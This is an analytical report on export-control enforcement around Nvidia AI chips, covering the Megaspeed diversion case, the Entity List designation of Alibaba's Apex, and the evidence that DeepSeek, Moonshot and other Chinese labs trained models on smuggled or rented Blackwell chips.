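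EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion for more than 136,000 GPUs, an average of about $34,000 each. Inspectors are said to have located about 86,000 of them, a less well documented figure that would leave some 50,000 missing, worth around $1.7 billion at the average price. Epoch AI estimates the gap at 111,000 H100-equivalents. This is consistent with 50,000 missing chips, since it works out to 2.2 H100-equivalents per chip, about what one would expect if four-fifths were B200s and the rest were H100s or H200s.

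The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled. Some may have been in crates or at sites that inspectors never visited, or Megaspeed may have resold them within the region. The import records and site visits also have different dates. Still, 50,000 chips would be hard to lose by accident. If they were all running in B200 servers in Southeast Asia, they would draw nearly 90 megawatts, and a data center of that size is hard to overlook. US officials also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware.

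There is some evidence that the chips went to China. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation of a site linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300s, among Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chips, to the server maker Gigabyte Technology. It is hard to see how a Blackwell rack could have reached China legally. But Huang's link to the site does not establish that the rack came from Megaspeed's stock, and one rack accounts for very little of the gap.

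### Seventeen months from inspection to listing

The Department of Justice (2026) published the official chronology on November 17 in a joint statement with Commerce. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in what became a criminal investigation.

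These dates are awkward for Nvidia's claim that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. Jensen Huang made the claim in May 2025, the month in which Commerce asked about Megaspeed, and Nvidia repeated it in July, a few weeks after it had stopped selling to its largest customer in the region. Nvidia evidently took the suspicion seriously enough to give up a lot of business, though it could argue that a suspicion is not evidence.

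The halt to sales did not stop Megaspeed's imports, either, according to a Bloomberg finding cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. At Megaspeed's average price, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer and more expensive. Nvidia's list covers only Nvidia's own sales, so a server maker or reseller with chips in stock could presumably have filled the orders, whether or not it knew about the ban.

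What happened next is disputed. The *New York Times* and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, and that their inquiry then stopped. Grunewald places the contact after Alice Huang's detention in Singapore. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the *Times* reported that Teter told the investigators he had the consent of senior Commerce officials. Commerce has denied that those officials told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department.

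吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, reads the joint statement as a rebuttal of these reports. The rebuttal is fairly weak because the departments promised to correct "inaccurate information" but never identified the errors, and they mentioned neither Teter nor a pause. In both versions, Commerce handed the case over in 2025 and Megaspeed remained off the Entity List for more than a year afterwards.

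Separate from the question of where the chips went, there are disputes about Alice Huang and her role at Megaspeed. The US government reportedly suspects her of spying for China, but 黃 reports that the Justice Department had not established that she was a Chinese intelligence officer, and Beijing denies the allegation. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls her Megaspeed's controlling shareholder, while the company says that she left on August 30, 2025, and has no role there now. Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she had made out.

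Press coverage does affect the timing. The *Times* published the espionage story on November 6. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that within days, Senator Maria Cantwell and others were asking Commerce why it had done so little. The *Financial Times* reported that Commerce had delayed listing Megaspeed. BIS, which had waited 17 months after inspecting the company, filed the listing on November 23, 17 days after the *Times* story.

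BIS may have had a legitimate reason to wait. Prosecutors may not have wanted it to commit the government to a version of events before a trial. They also often prefer that other agencies avoid alerting a suspect, though Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive. Or BIS may have been holding the listing back for its new rule on offshore rental, which took effect four days before the listing. The simplest explanation is that the scandal made further delay embarrassing. If so, a famous company has somewhat more to fear from press coverage than from evidence in a confidential government file.

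*DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) covers the new Super Micro indictment of December 8. The indictment strengthened the case against Megaspeed, but it charges three people, not the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

### Alibaba's deposit

One of the seven companies that BIS listed on November 23, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Its registered address is Lazada One, a Singapore office building that Alibaba and its online shopping subsidiary Lazada lease, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). The other six are Megaspeed companies or businesses connected with them.

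*US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Singapore corporate records, obtained by Bloomberg, that trace the money. Alibaba set up Apex in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, and on June 18, 2024, it paid Megaspeed as much as nearly $474 million in advance. Megaspeed put up shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral. Customs records show that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week.

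A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit on rented computing power. This is plausible. Small cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, known as neoclouds, often can't afford the hardware until a customer commits to using it. A customer that pays in advance will want security, and the Speedmatrix shares could have served as that security. A buyer of smuggled chips would have had little reason to record the arrangement in a corporate register.

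The timing suggests that Alibaba's money helped Megaspeed start importing chips. At Megaspeed's average price, $474 million would buy about 14,000 chips, roughly a tenth of its total purchases. Alibaba's commitment may have supported more purchases than that, because a deposit can also help a company borrow. But the payment doesn't show where the chips went after they arrived in Southeast Asia. If Megaspeed installed them in Malaysia and let Alibaba use them remotely, the deal was generally lawful in 2024. If Megaspeed sent some of them to China, Alibaba could have received them, unknowingly financed them, or just been a customer whose own machines stayed where they were supposed to be.

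Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex had "never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions." The denial covers only Apex and the act of diverting, and leaves open whether Megaspeed diverted chips or whether any part of Alibaba used them. The narrow wording may just be how lawyers answer an accusation of diversion. Alibaba made the same denial to the Chinese magazine Caixin (*美国将Megaspeed等东南亚公司加入出口管制黑名单 其中一家与阿里关联*, 2026).

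### What the rule accuses Apex of

BIS listed Apex without saying what it had done. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule, which justifies all seven listings by a "significant risk" that the companies take part, or may come to take part, in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users. The rule doesn't allege that any diversion occurred, identify the chips or mention Alibaba.

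BIS can list a company for past conduct as well as for risk, but it chose to cite only risk, even for Megaspeed, which it had been investigating since 2024. It had been much blunter about the Chinese companies it listed in March 2025. The pending criminal case may explain its caution about Megaspeed. The case explains its silence about Apex less well, unless prosecutors are also looking at Apex, which nobody has reported. Bloomberg could not find out what specific findings led to the listing.

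The consequences are the same as if BIS had made a finding, including the presumption of denial. Alibaba says it will "seek all legal avenues". The obvious one is a removal request to the same committee, which would have to agree unanimously. A lawsuit would be harder, because the export control statute exempts BIS from most ordinary court review of agency decisions. Alibaba would probably have to argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

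### Why list the subsidiary and not the parent?

The listing is an escalation in one respect. According to Bloomberg, it may be the first time Washington has used the Entity List against any part of Alibaba. BIS acted during a trade truce, based on risk alone, over a contract that was probably lawful when Apex signed it. A compliance officer at Tencent or ByteDance could reasonably conclude that size no longer fully protects a company and that BIS can act without proof of smuggling.

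BIS has not explained why it listed Apex but not its parent, Alibaba. It can list a whole group, as it did with Huawei and 68 affiliates in 2019. By November 2026 it had also approved H200 sales to Alibaba, so it was letting Alibaba buy restricted AI chips while treating an Alibaba company as too risky to buy an American office server. That is defensible if Apex's managers acted without Alibaba's knowledge. It is harder to defend if the concern is where Alibaba gets its chips, because Apex seems to have existed mainly to sign contracts, and the computing power was for Alibaba.

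All seven companies are in Southeast Asia, so BIS resumed listing without adding any in China. The DeepSeek decision apparently remains unpublished. This pattern would be consistent with an administration that wanted to look tough on smuggling without breaking the truce. Listing a company does not automatically restrict its parent, and would not do so even under the suspended Affiliates Rule.

The evidence against the parent may also be weak. Apex's name is on the agreement and the payment, and no public document shows that anyone at Alibaba's headquarters knew of a diversion. But the committee needs only reasonable cause, and a shell company would not decide alone to make a deposit of nearly half a billion dollars. Given how BIS had treated DeepSeek, diplomacy probably mattered more than the evidence.

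Losing Apex may not hurt Alibaba much. Another subsidiary can sign the next contract, and Alibaba may have already received much of the computing power it paid for. Suppose the company in the earlier example expects BIS to list at least a subsidiary whenever its use of smuggled chips is exposed, and that this would cost it $500 million, slightly more than Apex's whole deposit. The company should then refuse smuggled chips if it sees a 16 percent chance that BIS would list the parent instead, at a cost of $10 billion, compared with 20 percent without the threat to the subsidiary. Most of the deterrent still comes from the threat to the parent, which Washington has not carried out against any of the three big groups.

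The reaction in Southeast Asia may matter more to Alibaba than the rule. Malaysia's advice to shun the seven companies came within a day of the filing and went further than Washington required. The country's investment agency is to notify every data center operator (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it to get around American controls, and that its own investigation of Megaspeed was continuing.

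Alibaba now has a better idea of what would happen if BIS listed the parent company. It could lose its data centers in Malaysia within days, even if no US rule required it. This makes the threat to the parent more serious than it looked in early 2026, which may well be the most useful thing the large groups learned from the case.

### When renting is also dangerous

The threat of listing can deter a developer from using smuggled chips only if using lawful chips makes listing less likely. Apex apparently took the lawful route of renting chips abroad. If BIS listed it merely for paying a company that turned out to be a smuggler, then renting abroad carries some of the same risk as smuggling. A developer that could be listed either way has reason to choose between them on price and convenience.

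A customer can also do little about the danger. Alibaba could have checked that the machines it rented were running in Malaysia, but it could not easily have counted the chips that Megaspeed bought for other customers or kept in a warehouse. Despite its own vetting, Nvidia supplied Megaspeed until June 2025. It is hard to say what further checks Alibaba should have made in January 2024.

On the other hand, customers like Apex allow companies like Megaspeed to buy chips on this scale. If a rental company uses a respectable customer's deposit to order more servers than it installs and ships the rest to China, the customer has helped pay for smuggling without handling a smuggled chip. If customers are nervous about obscure partners, they should move toward operators that let outsiders count their machines. That would make diversion harder, even if it also made rental less attractive. Large groups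 can switch more easily than small labs because they have other operators to choose from.

BIS has not disclosed whether it has evidence that Apex knew about a diversion, and the balance between the two effects depends on the answer. If it does, it is punishing smuggling and leaving honest rental alone. But if BIS has only the contract and the payment, it is punishing a customer for its supplier's conduct. Other Chinese groups can't tell which is true, so they have to plan for both.

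In its November rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that Commerce will consider Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies involved in evading the new limits. Renting without a required license can therefore now put a company on the same list as smuggling. If BIS grants licenses to groups that apply openly, renting with a license will remain the safer choice, and developers will still have a reason not to smuggle. If BIS refuses most of them, a developer that needs Blackwells will have only forbidden ways to get them, and smuggling has the advantage that an operator in Malaysia who fears penalties can't switch off the chips.

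BIS could repair some of the damage by explaining what Apex did wrong. As of December 2026, a Chinese group knows that it should not have done business with Megaspeed, but Nvidia also did so until the summer of 2025.

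## The case against DeepSeek

Officials and reporters accuse DeepSeek of using smuggled chips more often than any other developer, but BIS still had not listed it when the agency listed Alibaba's Apex. The accusations first concerned H100s and then, from December 2025, the newer Blackwell chips, which are much harder to explain as legal stock. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment on either of the two main Blackwell reports, and nearly all of its accusers are anonymous.

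### The older dispute over H100s

According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3, the model it released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Tom's Hardware gives the number of chips as 2,048, so training would have taken about 57 days with all of them running. Chinese firms could lawfully import H800s until October 2023, so nothing in this account breaks a US rule.

In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen relays a good reason to believe the company's claim that it trained V3 on H800s. Many of V3's engineering tricks reduce traffic between chips, and Nvidia had slowed the links that carry this traffic on the H800 to meet the 2022 export limits. A developer with plenty of H100s would have had less need for such tricks.

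Allen also reports a rival claim from SemiAnalysis. Citing anonymous industry sources, it said DeepSeek and its parent had at least 10,000 H100s, as well as 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. Only the H100s are a legal problem, because exporters could never send that chip to China without a license. The two accounts could both be true, since DeepSeek could have trained one model on 2,048 H800s and kept H100s for other work.

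In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted this sentence from internal Nvidia records: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The abstract of DeepSeek's own V3 report contains the same sentence word for word, so Nvidia's staff were probably quoting it rather than independently confirming the figure. The records are more useful as evidence of which chips DeepSeek used, because they describe Nvidia personnel helping DeepSeek make its training more efficient. People working that closely with DeepSeek had some chance of noticing if the chips were not H800s, though they would not necessarily have seen everything else the company owned.

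Tom's Hardware writes that DeepSeek has faced several investigations over whether it got restricted hardware through intermediaries in Singapore. None is known to have led to a charge against the company.

### Dismantled servers, December 2025

The Information's report of December 2025 was much more specific. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), it described Blackwell servers that were installed in data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them, then inspected by companies that develop server equipment. The servers were reportedly then taken apart and shipped to China, where DeepSeek used the chips to develop its next model. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the report referred to thousands of chips.

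The sources were unnamed, so it is hard to judge what they could have known. Someone who worked for the smugglers could have seen the servers being dismantled, and a DeepSeek engineer would know which chips trained the model, but each might know only that part. The story covers both the smuggling and the training, so The Information needed either several sources or one very well-placed person. Bloomberg notes that the story did not specify the countries, which makes it hard for others to check.

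Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched". It may well have seen no evidence involving DeepSeek, but it usually learns little about a server after delivery. Its claim that such smuggling seemed far-fetched now looks weak. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed six months before the reply, and three months after it, prosecutors described a scheme in which smugglers allegedly built thousands of replica servers to fool inspectors. Showing inspectors real servers and moving them afterwards would be simpler. Still, the plausibility of this method does not show that DeepSeek was the customer.

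By October 2026, after B300 chips turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia was instead calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. A few thousand chips would be a tiny part of Nvidia's sales, but they would have been enough for DeepSeek to train a leading model.

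### An official points to Inner Mongolia, February 2026

The senior Trump administration official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026 said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were "likely" clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. If that is right, offshore rental cannot explain DeepSeek's access to them. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment.

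A senior official may see intercepted messages, satellite images and informants' reports that the public cannot check. The official may also have been partly repeating The Information's story, published ten weeks earlier, in which case the second account adds little evidence. Reuters called the statement confirmation by the US government, which seems too strong for one anonymous person who hedged on the location. But the official did not hedge the claim about Blackwells, which was risky to make about a model that DeepSeek had not yet released.

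The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Developers often don't disclose which chips they used, so the absence of that information from DeepSeek's documentation would not by itself confirm the prediction. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that more than 40 percent of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site give no recoverable public sign of the chips that trained them.

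### What DeepSeek and Huawei said about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on April 24, 2026, in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a method for overlapping calculation with communication between chips, which DeepSeek says it validated on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had never before put the two in one validation framework. However, the reported speedups, 1.5 to 1.73 times in general use, are for running a model and don't show which chips trained V4.

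News reports went further. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain by training on them. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reported more narrowly that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of Flash, the smaller V4 model, and that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia's. The narrower version is more believable because Huawei had every reason to claim as much of V4 as it truthfully could, yet claimed only part of Flash's training.

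Huawei chips had also let DeepSeek down before. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier planned model, R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run and went back to Nvidia chips for training. This account rests on unnamed people too, though it fits what is known of other labs. Epoch AI (2026), in an analysis of 1,604 Chinese AI job postings, makes the "best guess" that Chinese labs often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them to pre-train large ones. (Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training.)

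DeepSeek's decision to give Huawei early access to V4 is weaker evidence than it seems about which chips trained the model. Huawei got several weeks to tune its software, while Nvidia and AMD got no early copy, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, which relays a Reuters report. Chipmakers use such access to make a finished model run well for customers. Reuters did not report DeepSeek's reason. The company may have wanted to please Beijing or to keep Nvidia's engineers from looking closely at the model, and neither motive would show which chips it was trained on.

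### Traces of Blackwell in the published weights

Until November 2026, the Blackwell accusation rested entirely on unnamed sources. That month Unemployment Labs, a research outfit, published technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training starts, a developer fills a model with random-looking numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Faint traces of these numbers survive in the weights, the internal numbers of the finished model, which DeepSeek publishes. Unemployment Labs searched for the chip layout that would reproduce those traces.

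V3 matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H800, as DeepSeek had said. V4-Flash matched a B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched a GB200 or GB300, which combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own processors. The researchers confirmed the Flash result on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out specially configured AMD hardware, the only alternative they had identified. The method was also right for all 24 models they tested whose developers had disclosed the hardware. With about six trillion combinations to search, they expected the best match by chance to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For each of the six Chinese models they attribute to Blackwell, the strongest evidence was at least 49 standard deviations above random variation.

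The official's prediction about hidden indicators therefore seems to have been wrong, or at least DeepSeek missed one. But the official was right about Blackwell two months before anyone outside could examine the model, which makes the official's other claims somewhat more credible. It adds little support for the claim about location, because an official who knew only that DeepSeek was renting Blackwells abroad would also have been right about the chip.

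The test identifies the chip on which DeepSeek started each model. In principle, the company could have created the first numbers on a Blackwell and done the training elsewhere. If Huawei's statement is true, it did so for part of Flash, but doing so for all of Pro would be odd. Unemployment Labs writes that its findings do not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls. Press coverage was less careful, and Tom's Hardware calls the chips "banned" in the headline of *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

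### Old stock, Huawei or a rental?

A legal stock of chips can explain how DeepSeek trained V3, but not V4, because no legal stock of Blackwells exists. Huawei chips can explain at most part of Flash's training. The remaining lawful explanation is that DeepSeek rented chips offshore, which generally required no license when it trained V4.

DeepSeek could feasibly have rented the chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months (its full range is 750 to 6,000 chips). INF Tech, a far less prominent company, had access to about that many in Jakarta.

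Renting chips would also have been cheap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from, and active parameters are the weights it uses for each one.) DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A Blackwell chip that can do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 35 percent of that speed, would need about 3.4 million hours. At the November 2025 index price of $4.55 an hour, the final run would have cost around $16 million. Buying 2,500 chips on the black market at the 2025 price of about $61,000 each would have cost more than $150 million. The buyer would still own the chips afterwards, and DeepSeek must have needed many more hours for experiments, but training this model did not require smuggled chips.

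The two kinds of Blackwell system complicate the case further. Flash matches the chips in the eight-chip racks that Chinese dealers were selling in 2025. Nvidia mainly sells the GB200 and GB300 in two-tonne racks of 72 chips, and V4-Pro would have needed about 30 of those racks. They are harder to move discreetly, but they can be taken apart, and Bloomberg traced one to a data center in China. DeepSeek may have used smuggled chips for Flash and rented chips for V4-Pro, in which case The Information's story would be true but would not apply to V4-Pro.

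| Claim | Who makes it | Public evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s | DeepSeek | A design suited to H800s; weights that match Hopper |
| DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s | SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources | None known |
| Smugglers dismantled Blackwell servers abroad and shipped them to China for DeepSeek | The Information, citing unnamed people | None known |
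| DeepSeek's Blackwells are probably in Inner Mongolia | One unnamed official, speaking to Reuters | None known |
| DeepSeek started both V4 models on Blackwells | Unemployment Labs | The published weights |
| Huawei chips did part of Flash's training | Huawei | None known |

Of the claims against DeepSeek, only those that it used smuggled chips lack supporting documents. A year after The Information's report, no known seizure, indictment, invoice or shipping record ties a Blackwell server to the company. The Texas charges mention an unnamed "China-based AI technology company", but nothing public identifies it as DeepSeek. Prosecutors mostly charge sellers, so the lack of a charge against DeepSeek is only mild evidence in its favor.

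DeepSeek could answer the accusation by naming the company that rented it the chips, if there was one, but it has reasons not to. American officials might put pressure on that company, and Chinese officials might be displeased that a model the Hangzhou government had celebrated as a break from Nvidia was first developed on Nvidia's best chips.

DeepSeek very likely used Blackwell chips, though the odds that they were inside China are closer to even. Two reports say they were, but the reports may share a source, and DeepSeek had a cheaper, lawful way to get access to the same chips.

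### Why DeepSeek might take a risk that Alibaba would not

DeepSeek gives its models away, so people abroad can run them on hardware it doesn't own. Its foreign reach depends much less on foreign data centers and American suppliers than Alibaba's cloud business does. DeepSeek also had reason to expect to be added to the Entity List whatever chips it used. The House Select Committee on China, citing procurement records, reports that Chinese military institutions have begun to deploy DeepSeek's models, and BIS gave military research as its reason for listing Zhipu.

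The earlier example put the gain from 20,000 smuggled chips at $403 million, or about $20,000 per chip. On the best estimates, the two V4 models together may have needed up to 4,000 Blackwells, which at that rate would bring a gain of roughly $81 million. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, a company that would lose $10 billion from a listing should refuse the chips if it sees more than a 4 percent chance that exposure leads to one. A lab that would lose $1 billion should refuse only if it puts that chance above 40 percent. If a small order through a single smuggling ring cut the chance of exposure to 5 percent, the lab's gain would exceed its expected loss even if exposure always led to a listing.

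Smuggled B200 racks first appeared in quantity in China in May 2025, and The Information published its report in December. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek or its suppliers probably arranged the purchase between those dates or shortly before May. BIS was still adding companies to the Entity List until early October, and it had listed Zhipu, a close competitor, in January. In that case, the long pause in listings can't be the main reason deterrence failed. DeepSeek, a specialist lab, would have gone ahead while BIS was still listing companies, although BIS was not known to have ever listed a developer for using smuggled chips. Other labs would also have noticed that DeepSeek was still unlisted ten months after an official accused it.

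If true, the allegations against DeepSeek would show that at least one large developer uses smuggled chips, but not that Alibaba or ByteDance does. On these figures, the threat of being added to the Entity List has to be ten times as credible to deter a lab like DeepSeek as to deter either of those companies.

If the allegation is false, it doesn't follow that deterrence worked. DeepSeek could have rented because renting was cheaper.

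### Moonshot and the other developers

The accusation against Moonshot comes from a named official, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. On July 22, 2026, he wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with GB300s and had also "accessed" such chips in Thailand, probably for training. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, though Stan (2026) says in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. In *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, Li (2026) describes a US investigation into restricted chips that Moonshot accessed outside China.

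Kratsios had access to government intelligence and was willing to be held accountable for his claims. When he made the accusation about the chips, he also accused Moonshot of copying capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model, but he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Unemployment Labs later supported the chip accusation, finding that Moonshot had started Kimi K3 on a GB200 or GB300 and estimating that the training took 2,000 to 3,000 of them.

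The chips whose location Kratsios gave were in Thailand, so even if his account is correct, they were not smuggled into China. He claimed that DeepSeek had both "acquired" and "accessed" GB300 servers. The first claim is more serious legally, because buying the servers through a foreign affiliate without a license was illegal, while renting them was still generally lawful in July 2026. Kratsios did not say which servers had trained the model.

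The published weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 match the same class of chip. Officials place DeepSeek's chips in Inner Mongolia and Moonshot's in Thailand, but the weights can't confirm either location.

The same analysis includes two more developers, but no official has made a comparable accusation against either. MiniMax started its M3 model on a B200 or B300. Ant Group, the payments company in which Alibaba holds about a third, started Ling-3.1-flash on a GB200 or GB300. Ant has business abroad to protect, so its use of smuggled chips would weaken the deterrence argument more than anything alleged about DeepSeek. However, renting the chips would explain Ant's result as well as smuggling would.

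The most common claim about ByteDance concerns the B200s it rents in Malaysia. It keeps its main Doubao models closed, so outsiders cannot test their weights. In an older accusation, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) wrote in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent was using chips restricted under US export controls. By late 2024, "restricted" covered the A800s and H800s, which Tencent could have bought legally before October 2023.

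Unemployment Labs found only Hopper traces in the newest models it could read from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu. This does not show that the companies used only legal chips, because an H800, an H100 and an H200 leave the same trace, and only the H800 could have been legal stock in China in 2025. Zhipu's result is the most surprising because the company was on the Entity List and so had less to fear from using smuggled Blackwells than its rivals. If it really did not use them, price and supply are more likely reasons than deterrence.

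## What evidence would show that a firm relies on smuggled chips

The claim that a firm relies on smuggled chips combines several claims, and most evidence supports only one or two of them. For example, a trace in a model's weights can identify a type of chip, but not where the chip was or how it got there.

### Four claims in one

The statement is true only if all of these are true:

1. The firm used a chip model that nobody could send to China without a license at the time.
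2. The chips were in China when the firm used them.
3. They arrived without the license they needed.
4. The firm depended on them, meaning that without them its models would have come out much later or been clearly worse.

Each of the four claims could be false for a different reason. The chip might be an H800 from early 2023, the server might be in Jakarta, BIS might have licensed the shipment, or the firm might have had plenty of lawful chips and used the smuggled ones only for minor work. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 percent sure that all four are true (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

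How strongly a chip's presence in China suggests smuggling depends on the model. A Blackwell chip there almost certainly arrived unlawfully, but an H200 may now have a license.

Dependence matters most for policy but gets the least attention. A developer with 100,000 lawful chips and 2,000 smuggled ones has broken the rules, but losing the 2,000 would barely affect its work. The loss might set it back a great deal if those 2,000 were its only Blackwells and it trained its flagship model on them.

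Showing that a firm is to blame also requires evidence that it knew the chips were smuggled. A developer that rents servers from a data center in Inner Mongolia may not know how the operator got them. BIS needs much less proof to add a firm to the Entity List than a prosecutor needs to convict it.

### A serial number in Shanghai

The best public example of hard evidence is a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. Shanghai Shuoyao, a firm at the site, pledged the rack to a bank as collateral for 96 million yuan ($14 million). *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, says the rack's serial number appeared in documents that reached Chinese regulators in November 2026. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Bloomberg traced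 the number to the manufacturer through a public warranty database. A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

Shuoyao had no obvious reason to invent an illegal rack, and a lender would want to know that its collateral existed. The loan amount is also plausible. At November's asking price in Shenzhen of about $425,000 per chip, the rack's 72 chips would be worth around $31 million, and the bank lent a bit less than half of that. The filing is therefore good evidence of the chip model and its location, and so that the chips arrived unlawfully, although borrowers sometimes pledge goods they don't have.

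The filing does not show that any developer depends on smuggled chips. It names the rack's owner, not who ran models on it, and 72 chips are about 3 percent of what DeepSeek probably needed for V4-Pro. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shuoyao told Bloomberg its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". That statement does not explain where Shuoyao got the rack.

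The manufacturer's sales records could supply some of the missing information. Investigators should be able to find the first buyer in them, and that buyer's export papers should list where it promised to install the rack. If the listed location is Malaysia and the rack is in Shanghai, the rack was diverted, and investigators know whom to question next.

Serial numbers mislead investigators when someone separates the label from the machine, as the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly did using dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that people may also be able to forge the numbers on chips and racks. They consider it safer to screen with serial numbers and then confirm a chip's identity by cryptographic attestation, in which a powered-on chip identifies itself with a secret key built into it. Attestation requires access to the running machine, which American investigators are unlikely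 to get in Shanghai.

### Shipments, tenders and payments

Customs data can show that a lot of restricted hardware entered China, but seldom who received it. Records of individual shipments name a recipient, but it is often a freight company or a dealer, and the description of the goods may be false. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through every document from the factory to the receiving warehouse, as certifiers of sustainable commodities do. Forged documents can defeat this method, so it is most useful for checking that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden buyers.

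Tenders are better for identifying the buyer, and C4ADS used them to find most of the purchases it identified. But a tender only shows what an institution wanted, and a contract only shows that a supplier promised to deliver it. Even a delivered A800 may be lawful stock from 2023. Private developers don't publish tenders, so tenders provide no evidence about them.

Payment records link a firm to a supplier but do not show what the supplier delivered. Bank records of Apex's deposit to Megaspeed would look much the same whether the money was advance rent or something else. Prices are more revealing, especially about what the buyer knew. A developer that paid a dealer 50 percent more than the American price for a machine without Nvidia's support would struggle to claim it suspected nothing.

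### Software and power use

A lab's code can suggest which chips it uses, because developers often write software for one generation of chips. Blackwell chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly and Hopper chips can't, so a lab whose training code depends on this feature probably has some access to Blackwells. That access may be slight, since an engineer can write and test such code on a single rented server. Labs that give their models away also write code for users with better hardware than their own. The traces that Unemployment Labs found in published weights are stronger evidence because they come from the model itself. Both kinds of evidence can suggest which type of chip a lab used, but not where the chip was.

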